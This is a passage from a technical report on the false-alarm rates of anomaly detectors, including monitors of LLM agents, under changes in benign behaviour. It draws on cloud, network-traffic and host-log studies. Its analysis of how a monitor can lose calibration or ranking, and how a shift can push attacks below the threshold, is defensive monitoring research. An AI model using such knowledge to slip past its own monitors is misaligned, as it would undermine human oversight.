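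He based his requirement on studies of industrial control rooms, which suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. Having a language model review the alerts relaxes the requirement, but the reviews cost money and will contain some mistakes.

Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Facade*, their paper on Google's insider-threat detector, that a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 alerts. They designed their system for a limit of ten investigations a day.

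An operator can also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of *m* items and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *qk*/*m*, where *q* is the tolerated share. It then raises alerts on the items with the *k* smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps to the limit on average with conformal p-values, even though these are not independent. It still needs a large calibration set. In the fleet example, if *q* is 50 per cent and the procedure raises 36 alerts, the cut-off is 0.5 × 36/1,000,000, or 0.000018. An action can have a p-value that small only if the calibration set holds more than 55,000 actions.

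### Why F1 on a balanced test says little about alert load

Attacks and anomalies are far more common in published tests of agent detectors than in any normal fleet's logs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of test items. For Trajectory Guard, the recurrent autoencoder for agent logs, the share was 45.5 per cent.

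Many of these evaluations report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true alerts, false alerts and missed harmful items. F1 depends on how common harm is, because precision does. Suppose three detectors are run on a balanced test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign actions, and then on the fleet's million actions a day.

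| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on the balanced test | False alerts a day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.947 | 1,000 |
| B | 90% | 1% | 0.942 | 10,000 |
| C | 95% | 1% | 0.969 | 10,000 |

Detectors A and B score almost the same on the test and C scores highest, although B and C would each raise ten times as many false alerts as A. Detector A's F1 falls from 0.947 in the test to about 0.035 in the fleet, even though the detector is unchanged.

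A balanced test of this size is also too small to measure a low false-positive rate. Detector A would raise an average of one false alert per 1,000 benign actions. If it raised none in the test, its true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, because a detector with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of raising no alerts on 1,000 independent actions. At that rate, it would raise 3,000 false alerts a day in the fleet.

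The AUROC does not depend on how common harm is, but it does not give the alert load either. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold fixed on training data and an attack in 2 per cent of sessions, its precision was 7.6 per cent, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. They had trained this detector on labelled attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to benign-only detectors. Changing only the share of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious moved precision between 3.9 and 11.7 per cent.

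*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example for agents that fail at their tasks. Of its pooled test runs, 87 per cent were failures, and the detector's precision was between 97 and 99 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a recall of 63.2 per cent, the same detector would have a precision of 25 per cent if one run in 20 failed, and 6 per cent if one in 100 did.

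### Rates per action and rates per session

A false-positive rate means little unless we know what the detector counts. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector with a target rate of 0.1 per cent, which amounts to about one false alarm every three hours on data sampled every ten seconds.

For agents, the main choice is whether to set the false-positive rate per action or per session. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.1 per cent per action gives a benign session of 200 actions a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, chance of raising at least one false alert. Suppose the fleet's million daily actions form 5,000 such sessions, two of which contain all the harmful actions. About 906 benign sessions a day would then raise an alert, compared with about five at a rate of 0.1 per cent per session. Even if the detector catches both harmful sessions, 0.2 per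 cent of flagged sessions are harmful with the per-action rate and 29 per cent with the per-session rate.

False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks several parts of one input. *CANet* sets a separate threshold for each signal in the car and raises an alarm if any signal exceeds its threshold. With 20 independent signals and a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent for each, the overall rate would be about 0.2 per cent. *CANet* therefore warns that the rule works only if there are not too many signals.

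Actions in a session are seldom independent. Dependence changes how false alerts are spread across sessions, but not their expected number, which is 0.2 per session of 200 actions. If false alerts come in bursts of ten, only about 2 per cent of benign sessions raise any. That share falls to 0.1 per cent if either all the actions in a session raise alerts or none do, and rises to 20 per cent if no session has more than one false alert. The same false-alert rate per action can therefore produce rates per session that differ by up to a factor of 200.

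High scores in agent logs probably come in bursts. An agent that needs an unfamiliar tool may call it many times in one session, and a detector that takes earlier steps into account may keep giving high scores after one odd step. If so, the 18 per cent figure is too high for a typical day, and alerts arrive in sudden floods between long quiet periods.

Operators can avoid modelling this dependence by calibrating on whole sessions. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, takes the highest score in each healthy session and sets the threshold at a quantile of those maxima. Tavakkoli and colleagues do the same with their streams of requests. Actions within a session can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the sessions are exchangeable. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate a computer, also controls false alarms per run, and it calibrates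 on successful runs. With a limit of 10 per cent, its measured false-alarm rate was 6.6 per cent, and it detected 42.3 per cent of failures.

The drawback is a smaller calibration set, since a million actions yield only 5,000 session scores. Treating the actions as a million separate calibration items would overstate the evidence, because 200 high scores from one odd session may all have the same cause.

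Session calibration also requires later sessions to be about as long as the calibration sessions, a condition Tavakkoli and colleagues state for their own threshold. Suppose an operator calibrates on sessions of 200 actions and gets a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per session. If actions are independent and later sessions have 2,000 actions, each session has ten times as many chances to exceed the threshold, so the rate rises to about 1 per cent even if individual actions look as normal as before.

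## How a change in benign behaviour raises the false-positive rate

Most benign shifts change the anomaly scores themselves, so they raise the false-positive rate more directly than longer sessions do. With an autoencoder, the effect depends on both the size and the direction of the change, and in the linear case this dependence can be calculated exactly.

### Changes inside and outside the learned subspace

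The learned subspace is the set of points that a linear autoencoder can rebuild perfectly. For the report-repairing agent, it is the line in the direction (2, 2, 1). The residual *r* is the difference between a session and its copy. It is perpendicular to the subspace, and the score is ‖*r*‖².

Suppose that benign work changes and every session moves by the same amount *d*. Part of this change, *d*_in, runs along the subspace, and the rest, *d*_out, is perpendicular to it. The copy also moves by *d*_in, so that part cancels and the residual becomes *r* + *d*_out. The new score is

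‖*r* + *d*_out‖² = ‖*r*‖² + 2 *r* · *d*_out + ‖*d*_out‖²

The old residuals average zero, so the middle term does too. The average score therefore rises by exactly ‖*d*_out‖², and *d*_in has no effect.

If the agent's jobs grow so that each session gains four reads, four queries and two edits, the change runs along the line and the anomaly scores stay the same. For the same reason, the detector misses the distant anomalies that Bouman and Heskes constructed.

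Suppose a new rule makes the agent run three extra checking queries in every session. The change is (0, 3, 0), and its perpendicular part is (−4/3, 5/3, −2/3), which has squared length 5. The seven training sessions would then score as follows.

| Training sessions | Old score | Score with three more queries |
|---|---|---|
| Three with as many reads as queries | 0 | 5 |
| Two with two more queries than reads | 2 | 13 |
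| Two with two more reads than queries | 2 | 1 |

The average score rises from 1.1 to 6.1. With the threshold at 2, the highest old score, five of the seven sessions would raise an alert. The other two score lower than before because the extra queries bring them closer to the line.

Scores can also rise when the average session stays the same. If sessions vary more in directions perpendicular to the subspace, the average score increases by the added variance. A non-linear autoencoder learns a curved surface, so the same change may move some sessions along the surface and others away from it.

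With a larger code, the autoencoder would reconstruct more kinds of benign change, but it would also miss more anomalies. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, prove that a linear model that perfectly reconstructs several kinds of normal data must also perfectly reconstruct every combination of them. Suppose the agent takes on a second kind of job consisting only of queries. A linear autoencoder that covers both kinds would score a session with 2 reads, 100 queries and 1 edit at zero, even if neither job produces such a session. The original one-line autoencoder would score it at about 5,300.

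### From higher scores to false alarms

The effect on the false-positive rate depends on how the residuals are distributed. In the simplest case, there is one perpendicular direction and the old benign residuals are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is *r*², so a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent flags residuals more than 2.576 from zero.

If the mean residual then moves up by one standard deviation, the upper limit is 1.576 standard deviations above the new mean. About 5.8 per cent of benign sessions fall outside the limits, nearly all of them above the upper one. The table gives the same calculation for other shifts and thresholds.

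| Shift in the mean residual | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 0.1% | Threshold set for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 2.0% | 0.27% | 0.035% |
| 1 standard deviation | 5.8% | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| 2 standard deviations | 28% | 9.8% | 2.9% |

A stricter threshold still gives fewer false alarms after every shift, but its false-positive rate rises by a larger factor. A shift of two standard deviations multiplies a rate of 1 per cent by 28 and a rate of 0.1 per cent by 98, because a shift of δ standard deviations multiplies the normal density at a point *x* by e^(δ*x* − δ²/2), an amount that grows with *x*. For δ = 1, this amount is 4.5 at *x* = 2 and 33 at *x* = 4.

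This pattern depends on the upper tail of the score distribution. If the tail is exponential, adding a constant to every score multiplies the false-positive rate by the same factor at every high threshold. If the tail is heavier than exponential, that factor approaches 1 as the threshold rises. An operator who has not examined the tail therefore cannot assume that the figures in the table apply.

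In at least one measured case, false-positive rates exceeded strict limits by a larger factor than looser ones. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) studied phishing detectors that organisations calibrate on old public mail and then apply to their own. They trained the detectors on labelled mail, so these were not benign-only, but they set the thresholds on legitimate mail alone. On a newer collection, the false-positive rate of the better of two trained classifiers was 9 to 72 times a 1 per cent limit, depending on which older collection was used for calibration. At the strictest limits the calibration sets could support, between 0.28 and 0.43 per cent, the rate was 15 to 151 times the limit.

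Real encodings usually leave many perpendicular directions, and noise in some of them can mask a shift in others. With 100 independent, normally distributed directions of equal variance, a shift of one standard deviation in a single direction raises a 1 per cent false-positive rate only to about 1.2 per cent. The same shift in all 100 directions raises it above 99 per cent. A detector can therefore keep a low false-positive rate after a clear change in one quantity, yet flag nearly all benign activity when many quantities each change moderately.

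### A bound that holds for any detector

A more general result needs no assumption about autoencoders or normal distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For a fixed detector, "this benign session raises an alert" is one such event, so

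new false-positive rate ≤ old false-positive rate + total variation distance between old and new benign data

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof of the corresponding bound for conformal thresholds, which holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a version that also covers calibration data whose distribution was already changing during collection.

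Barber and colleagues point out that comparing the prediction errors instead of the raw data can give a much tighter bound, because applying the same function to two distributions never increases the distance between them. In the extreme case of the agent with larger jobs, the old and new sessions might hardly overlap, so the distance between them would be close to 1, but the distance between their scores is zero. For the one-dimensional normal residual, a shift of one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.38 between the residuals and 0.21 between the scores.

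An alert also depends only on whether a score exceeds a threshold, so the false-positive rate can change by at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, use a closely related distance to bound the error of thresholds taken from ranked scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is never larger than the total variation distance, but in the normal example both are 0.21 for the scores. The bound therefore allows a rate of 1 per cent to rise to 22 per cent, while the true new rate is 5.8 per cent.

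None of these versions gives much assurance at a false-positive rate near 0.1 per cent, because the distance is added to the old rate. To guarantee that the rate will no more than double, the distance must be at most 0.001. In the normal example, the mean residual could then move by only about a sixteenth of a standard deviation, even if the operator uses the distance between the score distributions. Estimating that distance to within 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.8 million independent new benign sessions, by a standard inequality for cumulative distributions, even if the old distribution were known exactly.

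Collecting more old data does not help, because it does not bring the old and new distributions closer together. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves say it is debatable whether such corrections have practical value in conformal prediction.

The bound cannot be much tighter without further assumptions, because some shifts nearly reach it. Suppose 1 per cent of benign sessions are replaced by a new kind of work that always scores above the threshold, and the other 99 per cent do not change. The total variation distance is at most 0.01, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

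### Loss of calibration and loss of ranking

False alarms can increase for two reasons, and a new threshold can fix only one of them. That one is loss of calibration, in which benign scores have moved past the old threshold but still rank below harmful ones. The table shows six benign and three harmful sessions scored by a detector whose threshold is 8. After the shift, every score is 6 points higher.

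| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12, 15, 20 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| After | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 18, 21, 26 | 67% | 100% | 1.00 |

A new threshold of 15 would remove all the false alarms and still catch all the harmful sessions.

When ranking is lost, benign and harmful scores overlap. In the next table, the starting scores are the same, but only the benign sessions shift, and some kinds of benign work then score much higher than others.

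| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12, 15, 20 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| After | 7, 8, 9, 14, 17, 22 | 12, 15, 20 | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |

No threshold would fix this detector. At a threshold of 17, it would still flag one benign session and miss two of the three harmful ones, and at 22 it would miss all three.

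Both shifts produce the same false-positive rate and recall at the old threshold, so these metrics indicate a problem but not whether the detector has lost calibration or ranking. The AUROC distinguishes the two because it falls when ranking is lost but stays the same when only calibration is lost.

One of Hakim and colleagues' phishing detectors clearly lost calibration on the new mail. Its false-positive rate was 22.5 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent, although it still ranked messages well, with an AUROC of 0.989. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) found a loss of ranking in *AnoShift*, a benchmark of ten years of network traffic, where an autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.20 on the latest years.

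AUROC can stay high even when a detector becomes worse at separating attacks from benign sessions at the low false-positive rates that matter most. If 1 per cent of benign sessions start to score higher than every attack, the AUROC falls by no more than 0.01, but a threshold strict enough for a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would miss every attack. Hakim and colleagues therefore also report a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 2 per cent. Another suitable measure is recall after the operator has reset the threshold on new benign data.

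Both measures require examples of harm, which the operator of a benign-only detector usually lacks. The operator can use confirmed benign sessions from the new period to measure the new false-positive rate, but not to check whether a new threshold would still catch harmful ones.

### What changes in benign activity

The simplest kind of shift is a change in how often familiar events occur. Yu and colleagues compared the share of each system call in cloud logs before and after three kinds of change. When the application or its version changed, the largest difference was more than 3 percentage points, not far below the 4.67-point maximum between normal and attack logs. When the underlying cloud software changed, the difference could exceed 30 points, so a detector using raw frequencies would rate such an update as more abnormal than an attack. The same application can leave a different log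 after this kind of change because some of the programs that run isolated applications put their own layer around system calls.

New vocabulary means events or values absent from the training data, such as a new tool or network address. Its effect depends on how the detector encodes it. Moon and colleagues found that network connections absent from training accounted for most of one model's false alerts on a test host called CLEARSCOPE. If a predictor instead replaces all unfamiliar items with a single "unknown" symbol, the anomaly score can fall as such items accumulate. Dragoi and colleagues warn that the symbol may be easier to predict than the right word.

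New combinations of counts can raise scores even when the distribution of each count stays the same. Suppose the report-repairing agent's reads, queries and edits used to rise and fall together but become independent. The average score then increases from 1.1 to 9.8, but an operator who checked only the daily count for each tool would see no change.

A shift to longer sessions can also raise the false-positive rate, as the calculation for sessions of 2,000 actions showed, and so can observing a persistent file or process for longer. The detectors that Moon and colleagues tested give each file or process its highest score over many time windows, so a threshold fitted to one day of observation may be too low for a week.

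These changes can be gradual or sudden. Suppose the mean of the normal residual drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a day. After a week, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent rises only to 1.07 per cent. With 10,000 benign sessions a day, that is 107 false alarms instead of 100, well within ordinary daily variation. The rate reaches 5.8 per cent after 50 days and 28 per cent after 100. A sudden change, such as a software release, causes more disruption at once but gives the operator a date to investigate. Both patterns appear in Dragoi and colleagues' data, where one detector's performance on normal traffic declined slowly for years and then dropped abruptly. They suggest that one cause may be a jump in the share of DNS traffic (lookups of internet addresses) from 4 per cent in 2013 to 37 per cent in 2014.

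A shift can also affect one source or all of them. Across 100 machines with equal traffic and a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the overall rate rises to 1.1 per cent if one machine gets a new job and all its sessions raise alerts. It rises by the same amount if the normally distributed residual shifts by one standard deviation on every machine. In the first case, an analyst can trace nearly all the extra alerts to one machine and its new job. In the second, the alerts are spread evenly, so the better explanation is a change in something the machines share.

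### New work and new harm can look the same

An operator rarely observes the false-positive rate directly. What the logs give is the overall alert rate:

alert rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Suppose the alert rate rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent because 1 per cent of sessions now show a pattern absent from the detector's training data. If those sessions are legitimate new work, the false-positive rate has risen elevenfold, but if they are attacks, it has not changed and the detector has caught every one.

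Benign and harmful changes in behaviour can produce identical logs, as when an agent uses an administrator's login first without permission and later for an assigned customer export. Any method that uses only these logs must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. A better autoencoder cannot solve this, and neither can a statistical test for shift, which would correctly report a change in both cases. The operator needs outside information, such as a record of what somebody asked the agent to do or a person's judgement about a sample of the sessions.

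Because attacks are rare, a new pattern is usually more likely to come from new work than from an attack. But an operator who treats every common new pattern as benign will also accept an attack that is repeated often enough. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes how this makes detectors hard to update. A detector that learns only from normal data needs clean new data to adapt, while a supervised one needs new labels, and both are hard to obtain. Yu and colleagues add that new logs usually arrive unlabelled and may contain attacks.

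### When a shift hides attacks

A shift can also lower the scores of harmful sessions. Suppose the report-repairing agent misuses its access in a session with 10 reads, 1 query and 5 edits. The session scores 45, while the highest benign score is 2. After the new rule adds three queries to every session, this one has 4 queries and scores 20, even though its harmful actions are the same. The highest benign score rises to 13, so the gap shrinks from 43 points to 7.

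If attack scores fall, a detector can also lose calibration in the opposite direction and miss attacks rather than raise false alarms. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, saw this when they replayed 703,000 network connections through supervised detectors. The AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, but recall at the fixed threshold fell to 8 per cent.

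The direction of a shift affects how many false alarms it causes. When Hakim and colleagues calibrated on the newer mail and tested on the older collections, no detector's average false-positive rate exceeded the 1 per cent limit. A steady or falling alert rate is weak evidence that a detector still works, because an operator would see the same thing if attacks had begun to score below the threshold.

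## What shift has done to detectors of network, cloud and host attacks

Few studies report a benign-only detector's false-positive rate before and after a shift at a fixed threshold. Most report AUROC or F1, neither of which is a false-positive rate. Yu and colleagues also report precision and recall for every detector in every setting of their cloud benchmark, which is enough to estimate the false-positive rates.

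### Cloud logs after a new application, version or runtime

The benchmark, CAShift, contains 27,000 harmless traces and at least 2,000 attack traces. A trace records the system calls that a running application makes. Yu and colleagues ran three widely used pieces of web software (WordPress, Joomla and Jinja2) on Kubernetes, which manages applications across many machines. Scripts imitated ordinary visitors by following links, posting comments and logging in. For the attacks, the researchers exploited 20 known vulnerabilities, half of them in the web software and half in the cloud software underneath.

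The researchers trained every detector on one setting, WordPress 6.2 on a common container runtime (the software that starts an application and isolates it from others on the same machine). They then tested the detectors on six changed settings: two with different web software, two with a different WordPress version and two with a different runtime. The other WordPress versions were older than 6.2, so those tests represent a downgrade rather than an upgrade.

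If a test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, then

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The best detector in the study was a variational autoencoder (VAE) that Yu and colleagues built. On the second WordPress version, it had a precision of 0.724 and a recall of 0.9995. Assuming equal numbers of attack and benign examples, its false-positive rate was 0.9995 × 0.276 / 0.724, or 38 per cent. The false-positive rates in the next table all come from this calculation, with the same assumption, and are not published figures.

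| Setting | VAE, false-positive rate | VAE, AUROC | Autoencoder, false-positive rate | Autoencoder, AUROC | DeepLog, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.5% | 0.926 | 3.6% |
| Application 1 | 14% | 0.993 | 3% | 0.989 | 40% |
| Application 2 | 15% | 0.995 | 13% | 0.992 | 58% |
| Version 1 | 12% | 0.994 | 17% | 0.903 | 64% |
| Version 2 | 38% | 0.978 | 49% | 0.896 | 18% |
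| Runtime 1 | 99% | 0.738 | 54% | 0.880 | 70% |
| Runtime 2 | 91% | 0.701 | 62% | 0.708 | 87% |

This report numbers the settings because the study labels them inconsistently. For example, the study's text calls application 1 Jinja2, but a later table lists the same scores under Joomla.

The VAE's false-positive rate rose at least fiftyfold in every changed setting. Its recall never fell below 98 per cent, so its errors were almost entirely false alarms. The plain autoencoder and DeepLog, the next-event predictor, also got worse in every changed setting, but the settings ranked differently by severity. Version 2 was the mildest shift for DeepLog but one of the worst for the autoencoder. The effect of a software change on a detector's scores therefore depends on the encoding and the model as well as on the change.

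A new runtime hurt the VAE most, making it flag nearly every harmless trace. Yu and colleagues found that detectors using event counts, such as one based on principal component analysis, performed better on the new runtimes. But by the same calculation, that detector's false-positive rate still rose from about 3 per cent at base to between 53 and 56 per cent.

### How far to trust the calculated rates

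The assumption of equal numbers of harmful and harmless test items is roughly right. CHIDS, the detector that sees only system-call frequencies, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 on both new runtimes. A detector that flagged everything would get these figures if half the test items were harmful, so about half probably were. The experiment's description gives 200 attack traces and about 150 harmless ones per setting, but the test items can't have been in those proportions, because the VAE's false-positive rate on the new runtimes would then exceed 100 per cent.

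Some of the published figures do not fit the assumption exactly. For LogAD, a detector that combines several kinds of prediction, the formula gives impossible rates of 111 and 101 per cent on the two runtimes. Errors of this size would not change the conclusion, because rates of 12 or 38 per cent are far above 0.2 per cent, but the second digit of any figure in the table is unreliable.

The base false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent is also uncertain. One false alarm in 150 harmless traces would be 0.67 per cent, but Yu and colleagues repeated each experiment on ten different splits of the data, so the 0.2 per cent may come from three or four alarms in about 1,500 test traces.

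The study probably also overstates how well the detectors would perform in use. Yu and colleagues tried various hyperparameters (settings such as the size of the network) in each scenario and published only the best results. An operator cannot do this after a shift, because choosing the best settings requires labelled attacks from the new environment.

### Which of these shifts a new threshold could repair

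The AUROC limits the combinations of recall and false-positive rate that any new threshold could achieve. At a given threshold, every harmful item that raises an alert ranks above every harmless item that does not, so the AUROC is at least recall × (1 − false-positive rate). Every missed harmful item also ranks below every false alarm, so 1 − AUROC is at least (1 − recall) × false-positive rate.

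On runtime 1, the VAE's AUROC was 0.738. At that AUROC, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of the attacks must flag at least 18 per cent of the harmless traces. On runtime 2, the minimum is 22 per cent. The VAE had become worse at ranking attacks above harmless traces, so moving the threshold cannot bring the false-positive rate back near 0.2 per cent without missing many attacks.

For version 2, by contrast, the VAE's AUROC was 0.978, so by the second limit some threshold with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would miss at most 22 per cent of the attacks, and might well miss far fewer. The AUROC stayed above 0.99 under the application changes and version 1, so in these four settings the VAE mainly lost calibration.

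Even so, a high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Yu and colleagues do not report recall at low false-positive rates, so we cannot tell from their results what share of attacks the repaired detector would catch at those rates.

One of the autoencoder's results is inconsistent with the same limits. On runtime 1, its recall of 68 per cent and calculated false-positive rate of 54 per cent would allow an AUROC of at most 0.83, but the published figure is 0.88. Either the test was far from balanced or the figures come from different runs. DeepLog's published AUROC values are close to those obtained by scoring each trace only as "alert" or "no alert". Such values depend on the threshold and cannot separate loss of calibration from loss of ranking, so the table omits them.

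Combined shifts degraded detection more than single ones. When both the runtime and the application or version changed, the VAE's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. Yu and colleagues report that reconstruction errors on harmless logs also rose further. A company that moves to a new cloud system may well change several of these at once.

### What retraining repaired and what it broke

Yu and colleagues then updated the VAE and the autoencoder with 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the labelled logs available from each new setting. They chose the smaller samples at random or by one of three methods. DeepGini takes the logs with the least certain predictions, ZOL takes those with the largest errors, and KM-ST groups logs by error and samples from each group. The table gives F1 for the random samples.

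| Setting | VAE, not retrained | VAE, 10% of new logs | VAE, 50% of new logs | Autoencoder, not retrained | Autoencoder, 50% of new logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | 0.934 | 0.669 | 0.984 | 0.897 | 0.813 |
| Application 2 | 0.929 | 0.817 | 0.992 | 0.897 | 0.818 |
| Version 1 | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.812 | 0.856 |
| Version 2 | 0.840 | 0.885 | 0.974 | 0.773 | 0.818 |
| Runtime 1 | 0.668 | 0.928 | 0.940 | 0.614 | 0.649 |
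| Runtime 2 | 0.687 | 0.876 | 0.903 | 0.626 | 0.645 |

Retrained with half of the new logs, the VAE recovered well in every case. Its F1 on runtime 1 rose by 27 points, the largest gain in the study. A new threshold could not have achieved this, because the old model no longer ranked attacks above benign activity on the new runtimes.

Retraining the VAE on a small amount of new data could make it perform worse than not retraining it at all. After retraining on a random 10 per cent of the logs from application 1, its F1 fell from 0.934 to 0.669. A detector that flags every item in a balanced test has an F1 of 0.667, so the retrained VAE was probably flagging almost every trace. When DeepGini chose the 10 per cent, the F1 was 0.573, lower than if the VAE had flagged every trace. Yu and colleagues suggest that too little new data leaves the VAE unable to distinguish the old patterns from the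 new ones.

For the autoencoder, by contrast, all 13 combinations of method and sample size lowered F1 under both application changes. On runtime 1, using the half of the logs that ZOL selected raised F1 from 0.614 to 0.886, while a random half raised it only to 0.649 and the full set to 0.662. Yu and colleagues attribute the worse result with more data to overfitting. On runtime 2, no method raised the autoencoder's F1 above 0.67.

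F1 also does not show the false-positive rate an operator would face after the update. The VAE's best F1 on runtime 1 was 0.940. The split between false alarms and missed attacks is not published, but if all the remaining errors were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be nearly 13 per cent. That is far better than 99 per cent, but it could be about 50 times the original 0.2 per cent.

Retraining took about a minute on one graphics processor, after two hours of preparing the logs, and the researchers describe this as negligible next to the human work of labelling. They did not test resetting the model's threshold without retraining, which would have taken less computation and might have been enough for the application and version changes.

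### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

CAShift covers abrupt, deliberate changes. The classic evidence on slow change is AnoShift, a benchmark that Dragoi and colleagues built in 2022 from network traffic recorded at 348 Kyoto University honeypots between November 2006 and December 2015. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate visitors, which is why 89.5 per cent of the recorded connections count as attacks.

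Dragoi and colleagues trained their detectors on harmless traffic from 2006 to 2010, and tested them on other traffic from the same years and on traffic from 2011 to 2013 and from 2014 to 2015. For each year, they used a fixed number of harmless connections per month and enough attacks to keep that year's original proportions. The next table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each item is alone, and counts an item as anomalous if this takes few splits. The masked model hides some of a connection's fields and predicts them from the rest.

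| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder, raw quantities | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| One-class SVM | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Masked model | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The study gives no false-positive rates, but a minimum can be calculated from the AUROC. By the limit used above, an autoencoder with an AUROC of 0.20 would have to flag at least 78 per cent of the harmless connections to catch 90 per cent of the attacks from 2014 and 2015. This is the clearest published example of a detector losing its ability to rank attacks above harmless activity.

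An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless traffic usually scored as more anomalous than attacks. Dragoi and colleagues measured the distances between the years' data and found that, by 2014, harmless traffic had moved far from the harmless traffic of the training years, while attacks had come to resemble that older traffic. Because of both shifts, a detector that still treated the older traffic as normal ranked the two classes roughly in reverse.

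Distance in time from the training data only loosely predicts how much performance falls. On the full data, the masked model's AUROC was 0.87 for 2013, 0.24 for 2014 and 0.39 for 2015. The large jump in DNS traffic came between 2013 and 2014, so the drop matches the change in traffic more closely than the passage of time.

More recent training data did not help much either. A masked model trained on data from 2006 and 2007 had an AUROC of 0.29 on data from 2014. When Dragoi and colleagues extended the training data to 2010, the AUROC fell to 0.21. Their best remedy was to train a new model each year both to fit the new data and to imitate the previous year's model. This raised the average AUROC by about 0.03 over ordinary training, but the AUROC on the 2014 data was still only 0.23.

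The first two rows of the table differ only in how the researchers encoded the length of a connection and the number of bytes sent in each direction. They had sorted these into 233 bins, narrow for small values and wide for large ones, so that all the detectors could use the same input as the masked model. The autoencoder's AUROC for 2011 to 2013 was 0.44 with the binned values and 0.87 with the raw ones. Most of its apparent decline in those years therefore came from the binning, but the collapse in 2014 happened with both encodings.

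Training on labelled attacks did not protect detectors from shift. XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.998 in the training years and 0.39 in 2014 and 2015. It failed almost as badly as the models trained only on benign activity, so the weakness is not limited to benign-only training.

The Kyoto results may not generalize well. Honeypots have no ordinary users, so the operators set up a separate server for email and DNS and labelled its traffic as harmless. A change in that one server's workload could therefore shift much of the harmless class, which would not happen in a busy office network. Dragoi and colleagues note that this harmless traffic is restricted. They also examined several collections of system logs and found no clear shift over time, so long recordings do not always contain such a shift.

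### Host monitoring, where the tests are short

For single computers, the main evidence comes from detectors that work on provenance graphs, but the public data are poorly suited to the question. Guerra and colleagues compared four learned detectors on less than two weeks of recordings from an April 2018 exercise held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. On one host, Theia, they trained on 11 April, set the threshold using 10 April and tested on 12 and 13 April, so the test shows only whether the threshold still worked after about three days.

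Guerra and colleagues also removed a known benign shift. The program that generated harmless activity on Theia changed its configuration during the exercise, so they used only the final stable period. This was sensible for comparing detectors, since every detector faced the same conditions, but it means we can learn little from the results about what happens when the work on a computer changes.

The most striking result came from a method with no learning, an allowlist of every program name and file path that appeared in the training period. Guerra and colleagues flagged any process whose name or path was not on the list. The table compares the allowlist with the learned detectors, each of which used its highest benign score in the validation data as its threshold.

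| Host | Allowlist, recall | Allowlist, false-positive rate | Allowlist, F1 | Best learned detector, F1 | Highest false-positive rate of a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 1% | 0.12% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.01% |
| FiveDirections | 4% | 0.14% | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.01% |
| Trace | 82% | 0.03% | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.08% |
| Theia | 60% | 0.24% | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.04% |

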